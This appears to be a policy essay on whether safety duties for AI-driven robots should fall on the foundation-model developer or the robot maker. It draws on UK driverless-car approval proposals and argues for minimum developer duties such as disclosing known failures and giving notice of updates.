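The best argument for placing duties on the base model's developer is that only the developer can examine the training data and correct the original weights. One thorough assessment of the base model could also serve every robot maker that uses it.

The developer of a foundation model doesn't know what the model will control. A mistake that makes a toy arm drop a block could make a heavy humanoid drop a pan of hot oil. Speed, weight, camera position and fine-tuning all affect the risk, and only the company that builds the finished robot can test them together. Making that company show that the robot is safe also gives an injured person an obvious company to sue. But a small robot maker may have no power to make a large developer reveal known faults or delay an update.

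British transport officials have been examining a compromise for driverless cars, in which an authority would approve a supplier's driving system separately from the vehicle. Their paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives tyres and lighting as precedents. It lists difficulties with the approach, including suppliers withholding information and unclear legal responsibility. It also proposes validating the system in vehicles, in addition to the separate approval.

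A base model is harder to approve separately than a tyre. A laboratory can measure how much load a tyre carries, and the result applies to many cars. Few of a base model's properties can be measured this way, because results vary with the product it is used in. For example, the detection rate depends on the camera, and the stopping distance depends on the robot. The safety case therefore has to cover the finished product, but it can't be complete unless the base-model developer has duties too. At a minimum, the developer should identify each version, disclose known failures, and give warning before changing or withdrawing a model.

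A robot maker that can't get those terms could use open weights, which stay the same until it changes them. But it would then have to keep track of newly discovered faults itself.
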